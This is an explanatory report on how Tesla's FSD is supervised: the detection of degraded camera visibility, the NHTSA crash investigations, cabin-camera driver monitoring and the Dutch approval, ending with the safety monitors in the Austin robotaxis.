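Tesla might have good reasons to make a veto permissive. If the program misread one green light in 1,000 as red, a driver who passes 20 green lights a day would have a needless stop about every seven weeks, and a hard stop at a green light risks a rear-end crash. A car also sometimes needs to pass a red light, such as when a police officer waves traffic through or when it turns right after a full stop, which most American states allow. A veto that released the car once it had stopped would allow the right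 turn, but it would also let the car drive straight on, as some of the cars in NHTSA's reports did. Nothing public indicates that Tesla has written such a rule, and a network trained on human drivers could learn to move off after stopping without it.

The system could still have a veto that shares the network's perception or applies loose rules, but there is no direct evidence of either. In the versions NHTSA examined, probably only the driver could stop the car if the network decided to run a red light, except that AEB might have braked if another vehicle was in the way.

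## What detects that the cameras can no longer see?

The degradation detection system in Tesla's cars is meant to detect when the cameras see poorly and warn the driver in time. Tesla built it in 2021, when it began to drop radar. Regulators have documented it better than any other supervisory layer in FSD, mainly because it failed. In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, the system either failed to detect the problem or alerted the driver only just before impact.

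### Why Tesla built it

Sun glare and fog can blind a camera but have little effect on radar, which sends out radio waves and measures their echoes. When Tesla's cars had both sensors, software could in principle detect that the cameras had failed if the radar still picked up a vehicle they had lost.

Tesla announced in May 2021 that it was removing the forward radar from the Model 3 and Model Y. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a second-hand Chinese account based on Electrek's coverage, reports that Musk overruled engineers who had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. It also reports that Musk later conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but he maintained that no satisfactory radar was available.

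According to NHTSA, Tesla developed the degradation detection system during its move to cameras alone and installed it by software update in both existing and new cars. The system is therefore older than the end-to-end network, and some form of it seems to have survived the switch to that network. Version 13 usually displayed "FSD degraded" when rain, snow or dirt limited the cameras' view, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13.2.9 performs better in rainy conditions, UPLs* (2025). The notes for release 14.1.4, which Tessie reproduces, list a smoother recovery "from degraded operation".

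Regulators asked about this problem before Tesla removed radar. In 2016 a Model S on Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, hit the side of a tractor-trailer. Tesla said the cameras had failed to distinguish the white trailer from a bright sky. Teslarati reported that NHTSA then asked how the car determined that input from its sensors was "compromised or degraded" and how it told the driver. Tesla's cars still used radar then, so a second kind of sensor did not guarantee that the car would brake.

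### What the system has to do

For its investigation, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear for itself. Wipers deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure settings with some bright light. That leaves glare, fog, dust and similar conditions, which the system has to handle in four steps:

1. **Notice the problem.** Mud on a lens is fairly easy to recognise, because the blocked patch stays still while the rest of the image moves. Fog and dust are harder because they are part of the scene, and a road hidden by fog can look much like an empty one.
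2. **Judge how bad it is.** Thin haze may only shorten the view, while low sun can hide everything ahead.
3. **Warn the driver.** The driver has to notice the warning and still have time to act on it.
4. **Stay engaged or hand over.** If FSD stays on, a network that sees poorly keeps driving. If it switches off, a driver who may not be ready takes over a moving car in fog.

The car might also slow down, which would give the network and the driver more time. Tesla Oracle describes a drive in a heavy downpour in which the screen never showed "FSD degraded" but did show "Maximum speed limited – Poor road conditions detected", so the software can apparently lower the car's maximum speed in bad conditions. Tesla Oracle attributed this to poor visibility, but the message could equally refer to a wet road. NHTSA has asked Tesla how it reduced false detections and the "false positive braking or slowdown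 events" that came with them, which suggests that detecting poor visibility can slow the car.

Tesla has also made one of the warnings less noticeable. In a 2024 update, it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, according to NHTSA, which has asked Tesla why. Without the chime, a driver looking out of the side window won't see the alert.

Tesla may have wanted fewer needless alarms, which are a problem for any detector of rare events. Suppose the cameras are dangerously blind in one minute of driving out of 10,000, and the system raises a false alarm in one minute out of 1,000. Even if it caught every real case, about 10 of every 11 alerts would be false, and drivers would soon learn to ignore them. Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alarms, but the system would also miss more real cases or catch them later.

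### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened its first investigation, PE24031, on October 17, 2024, after identifying four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. The investigation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. According to NHTSA, Tesla filed its report seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* took this to mean that Tesla started fixing the problem only after reporting a death. The dates suggest a connection, but Tesla may have known about the crash, or planned the update, well before it filed the report.

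Tesla also reported other crashes late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit after identifying numerous reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, NHTSA, 2025).

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded PE24031 to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the second stage of a defect investigation. The new case covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, about a third more than the first, and extends to cars from the 2026 model year. It includes nine crashes, two identified through Tesla and seven through crash reports or the media. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. Electrek noted that the agency usually completes this stage within 18 months, which would be around September 2027. NHTSA then closes the case or presses for a recall.

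NHTSA also narrowed the alleged defect. In 2024 it described the defect as a failure of FSD's "engineering controls" to react appropriately to reduced visibility, a description that could cover the driving itself. Since March 2026, it has described the defect as a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Under this definition, the car has to detect when it can't see through fog and warn the driver in time, but Tesla doesn't have to make FSD see through it.

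### What NHTSA found

NHTSA found that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions where the system missed the problem or alerted the driver too late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

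The system could fail to detect fog, or it could detect and record fog without warning the driver. To separate these faults, NHTSA asked Tesla in its first request, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), to describe every visibility alert, including those the driver never sees. For each crash, it also asked how many alerts of each kind the car had produced and how long before the crash the last one came. If the log contains only hidden alerts, the system detected the poor visibility but didn't warn the driver. Tesla's answers could show which fault occurred, but no crash-by-crash breakdown is public.

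Tesla told the agency that its update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. So by Tesla's own analysis, the update would probably have made no difference in the other six. Because this admission is against Tesla's interest, it is fairly strong evidence that the update doesn't solve the problem. Even in the three crashes, "affected" might mean only that the driver would have been warned a little earlier.

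NHTSA is concerned about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". But in March 2026, nearly 21 months after Tesla began work on the update, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. Its criticism of the updated version may therefore rest largely on Tesla's estimate rather than on crashes of cars known to have the update.

Nine crashes can't show how often the system fails, because nobody has published how often it gives a timely warning and the driver takes over safely. NHTSA says the count may also be too low because of gaps in Tesla's data and labelling. This kind of failure is especially easy to miss in a search of the data, because if the system detects nothing, the car's log contains no visibility alert. In 2024, NHTSA's definition of the relevant crashes included those in which the car detected poor visibility or a customer alleged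 it. In July 2026, NHTSA added crashes in which someone identified the poor visibility afterwards.

### What a late alert costs

A warning can be useless if it comes a few seconds late. Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, when a dust cloud hides a stopped truck 120 metres ahead. The driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. These figures are illustrative and don't come from any of the nine crashes.

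| | Alert at once | Alert after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before the alert | 0 m | 60 m |
| Distance while the driver reacts | 45 m | 45 m |
| Distance needed to stop after braking begins | 64 m | 64 m |
| Total | 109 m | 169 m |
| Result | Stops 11 m short of the truck | Hits the truck at about 95 km/h |

With the late alert, the driver starts braking only 15 metres from the truck and slows the car by just 13 km/h before hitting it. An alert one second before the impact would not help, because the car would hit the truck before this driver touched the brake.

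How far the cameras can see also determines a safe speed. If the same driver could see only 60 metres, the car could go no faster than about 73 km/h and still stop in time. A system that measured visibility could lower the car's maximum speed accordingly, without having to detect the truck.

### The July 2026 request

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. Number 7 covers almost exactly the delays in the example. NHTSA asked Tesla for the time between:

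- an obscurity first coming into view and the system recognising it;
- that recognition and the decision to stay engaged or disengage;
- the first detection and any alert to the driver;
- the alert and FSD switching off.

The agency also asked what the car does with its brakes and steering at or before a disengagement, and which conditions the system cannot recognise. It separately asked for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. With those figures, an engineer could calculate whether the warnings come early enough at a given speed.

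NHTSA gave Tesla until August 12 to answer its 24 requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including those on radar, photon counting and the individual crashes. The original deadline still applied to the questions about the delays, the missing chime and the detection software. NHTSA therefore presumably has a detailed description of how the system works, but Tesla's answers don't seem to be public. As of early December 2026, the investigation still seems to be open, and no recall seems to have followed.

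#### Vision Failsafe Ranker

NHTSA named two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it asked for the size of the training, validation and test datasets, the number of examples showing fog, glare or dust, the counts of correct and false detections, and the cutoff point.

These questions concern a classifier, a trained program that sorts its inputs into categories such as "clear" and "degraded". A classifier often produces a score, which ordinary code compares with a cutoff. If Tesla's software works this way, a neural network judges visibility, but engineers choose the score at which the car reacts and can change it without retraining the network. That would be a supervisory layer outside the driving decision, even though its hardest step, judging visibility, is also learned.

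The word "legacy" suggests that the first program is older, and "ranker" might mean that the second orders conditions by severity. NHTSA asked whether each car in the crashes had the Ranker installed, so Tesla probably introduced it after at least some of the crashes. It may be the update that Tesla began in June 2024, but nothing public confirms this. Not Tesla App's *2024.45.25.15 (FSD 12.6.1) Official Tesla Release Notes* lists a feature called Camera Visibility Detection, which could be the same software, part of it, or something else.

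The names also don't show what happens once the score passes the cutoff. "Failsafe" suggests the car moves to a safer state, but the software might only display a message. It is not publicly known whether the Ranker has its own network for processing the images or shares the one used for driving.

#### "Radar Saves Us"

Request 4 concerns "Radar Saves Us", a document that Tesla had already given NHTSA. The agency said the document appears particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using only cameras. It asked for the related emails, meeting notes, tests and safety assessments. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argued that the request focuses the investigation on the removal of radar.

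The title shows that someone at Tesla connected radar with safety, but not who wrote the document, when, or what it recommended. The document could be an argument for keeping the sensor, or a collection of cases in which radar detected something the cameras missed. NHTSA put the title in square brackets throughout its letter, as its rules require for information a company claims is confidential, so the document will probably stay secret.

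NHTSA is trying to find out what Tesla knew about the drawbacks of removing radar, though it hasn't alleged that the absence of radar is a defect. In Request 5, the agency asks for any tests in poor visibility from before or after the 2021 transition. It also asks Tesla to explain "regressions", a metric that the company often uses in internal documents about performance. In software, a regression usually means that a new version does worse at something an earlier version did well. A comparison of performance on the same foggy roads with and without radar would be the best evidence of the change's effect.

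#### Direct photon counting

According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. A camera's sensor measures the light that reaches each pixel, and a processor normally turns those measurements into a picture for people to view, a step that can lose detail in very bright or dark areas. The name suggests that Tesla's network uses the sensor's measurements more directly. This could plausibly help when the sun is low, but once a pixel reaches the most light it can measure, even the raw data cannot show what was in front of it.

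Tesla's claim, as NHTSA reports it, covers only glare. Fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the lens, so software can't recover all of the lost information by reading the sensor differently. Photon counting improves what the cameras see, but doesn't check whether they see well enough. The upgrade in release 14.3.8, which according to Tessie improves the network's understanding of low-visibility scenes, doesn't add that check either.

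An improvement of this kind could even make the detection system less reliable. If Tesla trained that system on ordinary processed images, its cutoff might no longer suit the new images. NHTSA asked whether Tesla had adjusted the cutoffs because of photon counting, which cars and software releases have it, and whether it would have helped in each crash. Tesla has not published its answers.

Tesla's other public claims could lead drivers to expect too much of FSD, which would give them less reason to take over when visibility gets worse. Replying to a video of FSD driving in reduced visibility, Tesla wrote that the software could drive "in whiteout conditions". When someone posted that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asked Tesla whether these and 13 other statements were accurate.

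### Why it can fail together with the driving network

The driving network and the degradation detection system both depend on the cameras, so if dust hides a stopped truck, neither receives an image of it. The network may plan a path through the truck, and the detection system can prevent this only by recognising the dust itself.

A classifier can detect reduced visibility because dust and fog change an image's colour and contrast, but it may not recognise a kind of dust that was rare in its training data. As with emergency braking, the classifier and the driving network are more likely to make the same mistake if the classifier reuses the network's processing of the images.

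Radar would help because it fails for different reasons from cameras. If the radar and cameras gave conflicting readings of the truck, that alone would be a reason to slow down, even if no software had detected the dust. But radar also has faults, and Tesla would have to decide which sensor to rely on.

Tesla's eight cameras are partly independent of one another. Low sun may blind the forward cameras while the side cameras still have a clear view, and software could detect the difference. But the side cameras can't replace the view of the road ahead, and thick fog affects all eight at once.

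In the crashes where FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead, the failure may have been easier to catch than in those where it never detected one. A car can't vanish in a second, so its sudden disappearance from the images is evidence that something is wrong. NHTSA doesn't give separate numbers for the two kinds of failure.

The crashes NHTSA examined show that the network and the detection system can fail together, but not how often they do. If the detection system had warned the driver early enough, there would probably have been no crash to examine, so the sample consists mostly of cases in which both failed.

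A robotaxi without a driver has nobody to take over after a warning on the screen, so the car itself has to slow down, stop or get help from remote staff. Before the Austin service began, NHTSA asked Tesla how its robotaxis would handle glare, fog, dust, rain and snow, and whether they would respond differently if conditions worsened partway through a ride, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Tesla's Austin 'Robotaxi' plan raises questions from U.S. safety agency*. There seems to be no public answer from Tesla.

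## How does the car supervise its driver?

Tesla's cars monitor the driver as well as the road because the driver must be alert to act on warnings, such as one about fog, and is the main safeguard against speeding and running red lights in FSD (Supervised). If the driver ignores warnings from the driver monitoring system (DMS), the car can bring itself to a stop, and repeated lapses lead to a week's suspension from FSD (Supervised). Tesla's manuals describe these steps but don't specify how long a driver may look away before the first warning.

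### From a glance away to a week's suspension

The main sensor is the cabin camera above the rear-view mirror. In its European submission, Tesla explains that a neural network estimates where the driver is looking from the eyes, the position of the head and other inputs. According to Tesla's US manual, the driver can't switch the monitoring off, and it still works if the driver wears sunglasses. While FSD is on, the car responds to inattention as follows:

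1. If the driver repeatedly looks away from the road, the car displays a request to pay attention, which clears when the driver looks back. It displays a similar reminder if the camera detects a handheld device.
2. If the camera has no clear view of the driver's hands and arms, the car periodically asks for a slight turning force on the steering wheel.
3. If the driver keeps ignoring these prompts, the warnings escalate until FSD becomes unavailable for the rest of the drive. Tesla calls this a strikeout.
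4. If the driver still doesn't steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a complete stop.
5. After five strikeouts, the owner loses FSD for a week. Tesla forgives a strikeout after three and a half days without another.

Tesla's submission also describes a "Take Over Immediately" sequence, which comes after prolonged inattention and before the controlled stop. According to the US manual, the car shows the same message when it is unable to steer, so the message alone doesn't show whether the driver or the car caused the problem.

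A neural network judges where the driver is looking, but ordinary code almost certainly counts the strikeouts and the days of suspension, since these are fixed numbers. The warning thresholds may vary, because Tesla tells European regulators that the escalation "adapts to driving context and driver behavior" and refers them to an annex for the details.

Driver monitoring can withdraw FSD from someone who isn't watching the road, but it doesn't check the driving itself, so it can't correct a bad turn. The driving network presumably still steers during the controlled stop. The manual mentions slowing and stopping but not pulling over, so the car may stop in its lane.

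FSD also disengages if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat, and after automatic emergency braking. That last rule is a clear sign that emergency braking takes priority over the driving network. It also means that a driver who has just failed to prevent a near-collision must take over immediately.

### When the driver overrules the software

A driver can end FSD by braking, steering or pressing a button on the wheel. Pressing the accelerator makes the car go faster but leaves FSD on. Tesla warns in its manual for the Dutch market that while the driver is pressing the accelerator, the car may not brake for obstacles, hold its lane in curves or obey traffic signals.

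This priority applied even in a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, on June 19, 2026. A 2025 Model 3 drove straight through the junction at the end of a residential street, hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, published its first findings in July in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). According to the report, the driver had engaged FSD but overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

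ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reports that the driver said the car was in self-driving mode. That is compatible with the NTSB's finding, since FSD was on. He faces a manslaughter charge and had not entered a plea by mid-July. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out. It also says the NTSB blamed him rather than FSD, but that overstates the board's findings, which are preliminary. The board is still determining the probable cause. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) is more careful, using "suggests" in its headline.

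Letting the driver override the network protects against the network's mistakes, but it also lets the driver's mistakes through. The NTSB's notice doesn't report what the cabin camera recorded, or whether Tesla's protection against pressing the wrong pedal activated. If a driver did lose consciousness with a foot on the accelerator, the camera would have very little time to detect it, because a Model 3 can reach 70 mph in well under ten seconds. A system that waits for repeated glances away would probably react too late.

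In September 2026, Tesla added an exception to the driver's priority over FSD, letting the driving network supervise the human in some situations. With release 14.3.9, FSD can switch itself on while a human is driving if the car detects an imminent collision that emergency braking may not prevent. Gear Live's *Tesla’s FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You’re the One Driving* (2026) reports that it can also do so if the car judges that the driver is heavily distracted or switched FSD off by accident. The software must therefore distinguish accidental disengagements from deliberate ones, because a driver who grabs the wheel to keep FSD away from a barrier doesn't want it to switch back on.

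### From hands on the wheel to eyes on the road

Tesla has changed both the penalties and what it asks of drivers. Tesla announced in its 2021 release notes, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Full Self-Driving (Beta) Suspension*, that the cabin camera could detect inattention and alert the driver. At first, drivers lost FSD after three to five strikes, depending on whether the car had a cabin camera, and had to wait until Tesla cleared everyone's strikes at once. Not Tesla App's *Tesla Reduces FSD Beta 'Jail' Sentence* reports that some waited more than six months. An update then cut the suspension to about two weeks, and it is now one week.

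In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. NHTSA had concluded that Autosteer, the lane-keeping function of Autopilot, might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla's remedy, a software update, made the alerts more prominent and added checks on the driver. In April 2024, after further crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

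Tesla also began to drop routine steering-wheel prompts in 2024. With update 2024.9.5, monitoring relied primarily on the cabin camera. Notebookcheck reported that the wheel prompts would return if the car had no cabin camera, the cabin was too dark, or the driver wore sunglasses or a low-brimmed hat. The notes in Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2* describe the same change for cars using FSD. The current manual no longer treats sunglasses as an obstacle, so Tesla has either improved the camera's software or accepted a poorer view of the driver's eyes.

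An earlier edition of Tesla's manual called FSD "a hands-on feature" and told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The newer wording asks them to pay attention and be ready to take over. The change could make supervision better or worse. A camera can check where the driver is looking, while a hand on the wheel is little evidence of that. But a driver whose hands are already on the wheel is closer to taking over.

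#### Musk's reply about texting

In December 2025, an FSD user said on X that he had been on his phone for an extended period and asked whether he could text and drive with release 14.2.1. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Tesla's manual tells drivers not to use handheld devices, and most American states ban texting while driving.

Musk may have meant that the car now allowed phone use in light traffic. His remark is consistent with Tesla's statement that the escalation adapts to the driving context, but neither statement shows what the software did in that release. Loosening the threshold would be a simple change, and owners would notice only that the car warned them less often.

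NHTSA included the reply in its July 2026 letter about crashes in poor visibility. The agency asked whether the statement was accurate, whether it implied more automation than the car has, and whether Tesla had taken steps to correct it. It asked the same questions about a video Musk had shared of a driver making espresso with FSD on. The driver sits with legs crossed away from the pedals, leans back out of reach of the wheel and says, "I think I can even take a nap".

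NHTSA also asked Tesla to identify every acceptable position for a driver's hands and every acceptable activity while FSD is on. It requested Tesla's research on how quickly drivers react when they must intervene, including how Tesla recruited the participants. That research would be more informative than any rule about hands, because it would measure whether drivers can take over in time. Tesla's answers don't seem to be public.

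### What Tesla asked Europe to allow

The European version has stricter conditions. Drivers in the Netherlands must watch a tutorial and pass a quiz before using FSD, whereas under an American manual from early 2026 they only have to accept an on-screen notice. Dutch drivers may take their hands off the wheel in what the car calls "hands-ready mode", but must keep them empty. The American manual warns only about handheld devices. Tesla's New Zealand manual follows the American approach, so the empty-hands rule seems to be a European requirement. The strikeouts and suspensions are the same in all three countries.

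Cars for the Dutch market can also monitor the driver when FSD is off. Tesla's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning* describes a function that starts once the car has travelled above 20 km/h for a minute. Drivers can disable it, but only for the current drive.

Tesla needed exemptions for the hands-free arrangement because UN Regulation 171 calls for driver-assistance systems to prompt drivers to put their hands on the wheel. The first two of Tesla's five exemption requests cover manoeuvres that FSD starts by itself, and would in effect replace this physical check with a visual one.

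The third request, to start manoeuvres regardless of the driver's state, raises a harder problem because it applies even while FSD is warning the driver to pay attention. The car could therefore begin changing lanes while warning the driver to look up from a phone.

There are reasonable arguments for letting the car change lanes when its driver glances away. If it refused, it might miss an exit or stay behind an obstacle, and a late manoeuvre can be more dangerous than an early one. But Tesla relies on the driver to catch the network's mistakes, and the network has more opportunities to make one when changing lanes than when staying in lane.

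A check of the driver's attention could be used to block individual manoeuvres, but Tesla asked not to have such a check. Under the arrangement it proposed, the monitoring would warn the driver and eventually shut off FSD altogether, but it would not prevent a particular lane change.

### What the warning counts can measure

To support these requests, Tesla examined lane changes and driver fatigue in Studies 3 and 4 of its submission. The results are favourable, but most of the evidence about attention comes from the same monitoring system that Tesla is trying to justify.

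#### Lane changes

Tesla counted 513 million lane changes under FSD in North America between October 6 and December 5, 2025. In 2.5% of them, the car had issued a monitoring warning in the preceding seven seconds, and in 0.6% it had asked the driver to look at the road. Tesla concludes that drivers are highly attentive when the car changes lanes.

The 2.5% includes requests to look at the road and requests to put hands on the wheel. About three quarters of the 13 million lane changes with a warning had only a hands request, which the car can issue just because the camera has a poor view of the driver's arms. The 0.6% is therefore the better measure of how often the car detected drivers looking away.

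Even that figure is a count of warnings, and estimating inattention from it requires knowing how accurate the monitor is. Suppose drivers are inattentive before a share *p* of lane changes. The monitor warns them in a share *s* of those cases, and wrongly warns attentive drivers in a share *f* of the others. The warning rate is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. With no false warnings, a rate of 0.6% means drivers were inattentive before about 0.7% of lane changes if the monitor catches 90% of inattentive drivers, 6% if it catches 10%, and 30% if it catches 2%. Tesla doesn't report *s* or *f* in these studies.

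The count also depends on Tesla's threshold for issuing a warning. If the car let drivers look away for twice as long, it would issue fewer warnings and the drivers would appear more attentive. Release 14.2.1, the release in the texting exchange, was already in use during the study period. If Tesla made the monitoring more permissive in that release, the result would have improved even if no driver watched the road more closely.

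Drivers have also fooled the camera check. InsideEVs' *Man Goes On Road Trip In Tesla* describes a video of a man napping in the front seat.

Collisions are better evidence, because Tesla records them independently of the cabin camera. In a slightly shorter period, it counted these minor collisions during lane changes:

| Road | FSD | Manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Highways | 8 in 163 million lane changes | 528 in 106 million |
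| Other roads | 34 in 214 million | 1,158 in 394 million |

Tesla calculates reductions of 99% and 95%. Some of the difference may arise because people squeeze into gaps that FSD would decline. Tesla also counted only lane changes made with the turn signal on. But the difference is so large that these factors probably don't explain all of it.

The table still provides little support for the third exemption, for inattentive drivers. Tesla doesn't separately report how many collisions followed a warning. If warnings made no difference to the risk, only about one of the 42 collisions under FSD would be expected to follow a warning. Even if distraction doubled or tripled the risk, the increase would be hard to detect with so few collisions.

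#### Where drivers look

Tesla also used the cabin cameras in its European engineering cars to see whether drivers checked their surroundings in the five seconds before crossing a lane line. It compared 16,013 lane changes under FSD with 12,294 made manually. For changes to the left, drivers made at least one relevant check 92.4% of the time under FSD and 90.7% when driving manually. For changes to the right, the figures were 91.8% and 81.4%.

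Tesla calls this strong evidence against complacency, but the people in these cars were trained to supervise FSD. It says ride-along drives with untrained drivers gave consistent results, which it submitted in a separate document. Glances at the touchscreen, at a mirror or out of a side window also counted as relevant checks. Drivers using FSD have good reason to look at the screen to see what the car is about to do. That is a form of supervision, but the screen won't show a motorcycle that the cameras have missed.

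#### Fatigue

In Study 4, Tesla compared fatigue events that the cabin monitoring detected on North American highways in 2025. It counted 701 in about 1.6 million miles under FSD and 2,744 in about 2.1 million miles of manual driving, which is 67% fewer per mile under FSD.

FSD might well make driving less tiring, since the driver doesn't have to steer or adjust the speed. But the comparison has the same weaknesses as Tesla's other fleet statistics, and it doesn't account for trip length. The sample is only about 0.1% of the highway miles that Tesla's customers drove with FSD that year, and Tesla doesn't explain how it chose the sample.

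The car counts yawns and blinks for its drowsiness warning, according to InsideEVs. Tesla also writes in its submission that the warning appears when the car identifies "fatigued driving patterns". If these patterns include drifting within the lane, the car would find fewer of them under FSD because the driver isn't steering.

Tesla concludes from the result that drivers are less tired under FSD and that driver monitoring "remains effective" without prompts to hold the wheel. A fall in detected fatigue can't establish that the monitoring remains effective, because the number of detected events would also have fallen if the monitoring had stopped working well.

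When the Netherlands approved FSD, Electrek (2026) cited an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month with adaptive cruise control. Electrek argued that the risk is higher with FSD because the system is more capable. That is plausible, but the study was not about FSD, and camera-based warnings about phone use might offset some of the effect.

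### Why the Dutch regulator approved it

The RDW examined FSD (Supervised) for more than a year and a half before approving it. It stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. The RDW says that drivers need not keep their hands on the wheel but must be able to take over immediately, and that reading a newspaper while driving is neither permitted nor possible. It argues that "continuous strict monitoring of the driver" makes the system safer than other driver-assistance systems.

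This argument fits the design of a Level 2 system. A capable system that monitors its driver closely could be safer than a simpler one with little monitoring. But the conclusion depends on how reliably the camera detects inattention. The RDW has not published figures for that or for the systems it used as a comparison, and says manufacturers' commercial secrets limit what it can disclose.

On April 16, the European Transport Safety Council wrote to the RDW with questions about the approval. Its announcement, *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), doesn't list the questions, and no reply seems to be public.

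In June, NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that independent researchers had described the safety statistics Tesla gave the RDW as misleading marketing. Two days later, the RDW denied that Tesla had supplied misleading data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

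After a parliamentary debate on June 16, the regulator RDW published a fuller account of its work, *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. According to this document, RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD. It compared the test cars with recent Teslas without FSD, which is fairer than comparing them with much older cars. RDW's own experts also reviewed Tesla's statistics.

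In the new account, the RDW also wrote that strict monitoring makes the system "at least as safe as" other driver-assistance systems, where it had earlier written "safer than". It didn't explain the change. The weaker claim is closer to Article 39's test of equivalent safety, and it is easier to defend with the evidence the RDW describes.

The Dutch regulator, the RDW, reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That is only about 600 kilometres per car, and it isn't clear whether FSD was on for the whole distance. At the rate in Tesla's North American data, cars under FSD would have about three major collisions over that distance. Having none would be mildly encouraging, but the RDW doesn't define a relevant incident and might not count a crash in which another driver was at fault.

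For now, Tesla must report on the system's operation and safety every month instead of every year. The RDW can investigate further or impose measures on Tesla if the data justify it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator checks them once they are on the road.

The RDW also warns that the American and European versions of FSD use different software and are not comparable. Tesla's count of 513 million lane changes comes from North America and, as Tesla notes, from cars using the North American monitoring system. If the versions differ as much as the RDW says, that count is weak evidence of how well the European monitoring works. The RDW's own tests and the European mileage are more relevant, but detailed results are not public.

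#### A new name

Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026. *Tesla wijzigt naam rijassistent na kritiek* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) linked the change to years of criticism that the company had promoted the system as fully self-driving. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe* (Moon, 2026) noted that Tesla was also seeking approval in more countries.

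In November the RDW approved changes that will put the new name on the car's display, in the manual and in all other information for the driver, according to RDW's *News*. IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) reported that the changes also lower the speed margin, reset it to zero each time the car starts and turn other speed functions off by default. The RDW found that the changes would not harm how the system works. It left the existing approval in place and informed the nine other EU countries that had accepted it.

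Germany had said it would vote for EU-wide approval if Tesla changed the name and limited the speed margin to 10%. None of the reported changes concerns the cabin camera or its warnings. But the name may affect supervision, because drivers who expect a car to drive itself have less reason to watch the road. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its research on how well American owners understand the system's limits, but the system is still called Full Self-Driving in the US.

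## What did the safety monitors do in the Austin robotaxis?

When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin on June 22, 2025, an employee in each car supervised the driving software, as the driver does in an owner's Tesla. This safety monitor could stop the car or ask remote staff for help. According to Tesla's crash reports, monitors asked for help before two of the 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes the monitors prevented. By August 2026, the Austin robotaxis apparently carried passengers without monitors.

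### A small fleet on chosen streets

Tesla prepared roughly ten cars for the launch, according to a June 2025 article that techyes reproduced. Bloomberg reported that NHTSA asked for the fleet's size, but Tesla's answer isn't public. The first riders were mostly influencers and other invited guests. Gizmodo's *Tesla and Elon Musk Sued by Shareholders* noted that Tesla kept the cars to a relatively small part of the city, and ArenaEV's *Tesla Robotaxis in Austin get a driver in a legal sidestep* reported that it kept them to lower-speed streets. Tesla enlarged the area after three weeks and added highways on September 1.

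The map limits where the robotaxis can drive, and Tesla sets it outside the driving network. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*, a guide for police, firefighters and ambulance crews dated August 21, 2025, says the system's operating conditions include all public roads, from rural roads to freeways, at any time of day or night. The robotaxis were still avoiding highways at that point, so the map kept them to far fewer roads than Tesla said the system could handle.

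Tesla can also change the map within minutes. If an officer phones to report a closed road, Tesla blocks robotaxi service within 1,000 feet of the closure for about an hour, or longer on request. It isn't publicly known how Tesla enforces the boundary. Software in the car may stop it at the edge, or Tesla's dispatch software may only refuse rides and routes through the area, in which case a car that took a wrong turn could still enter.

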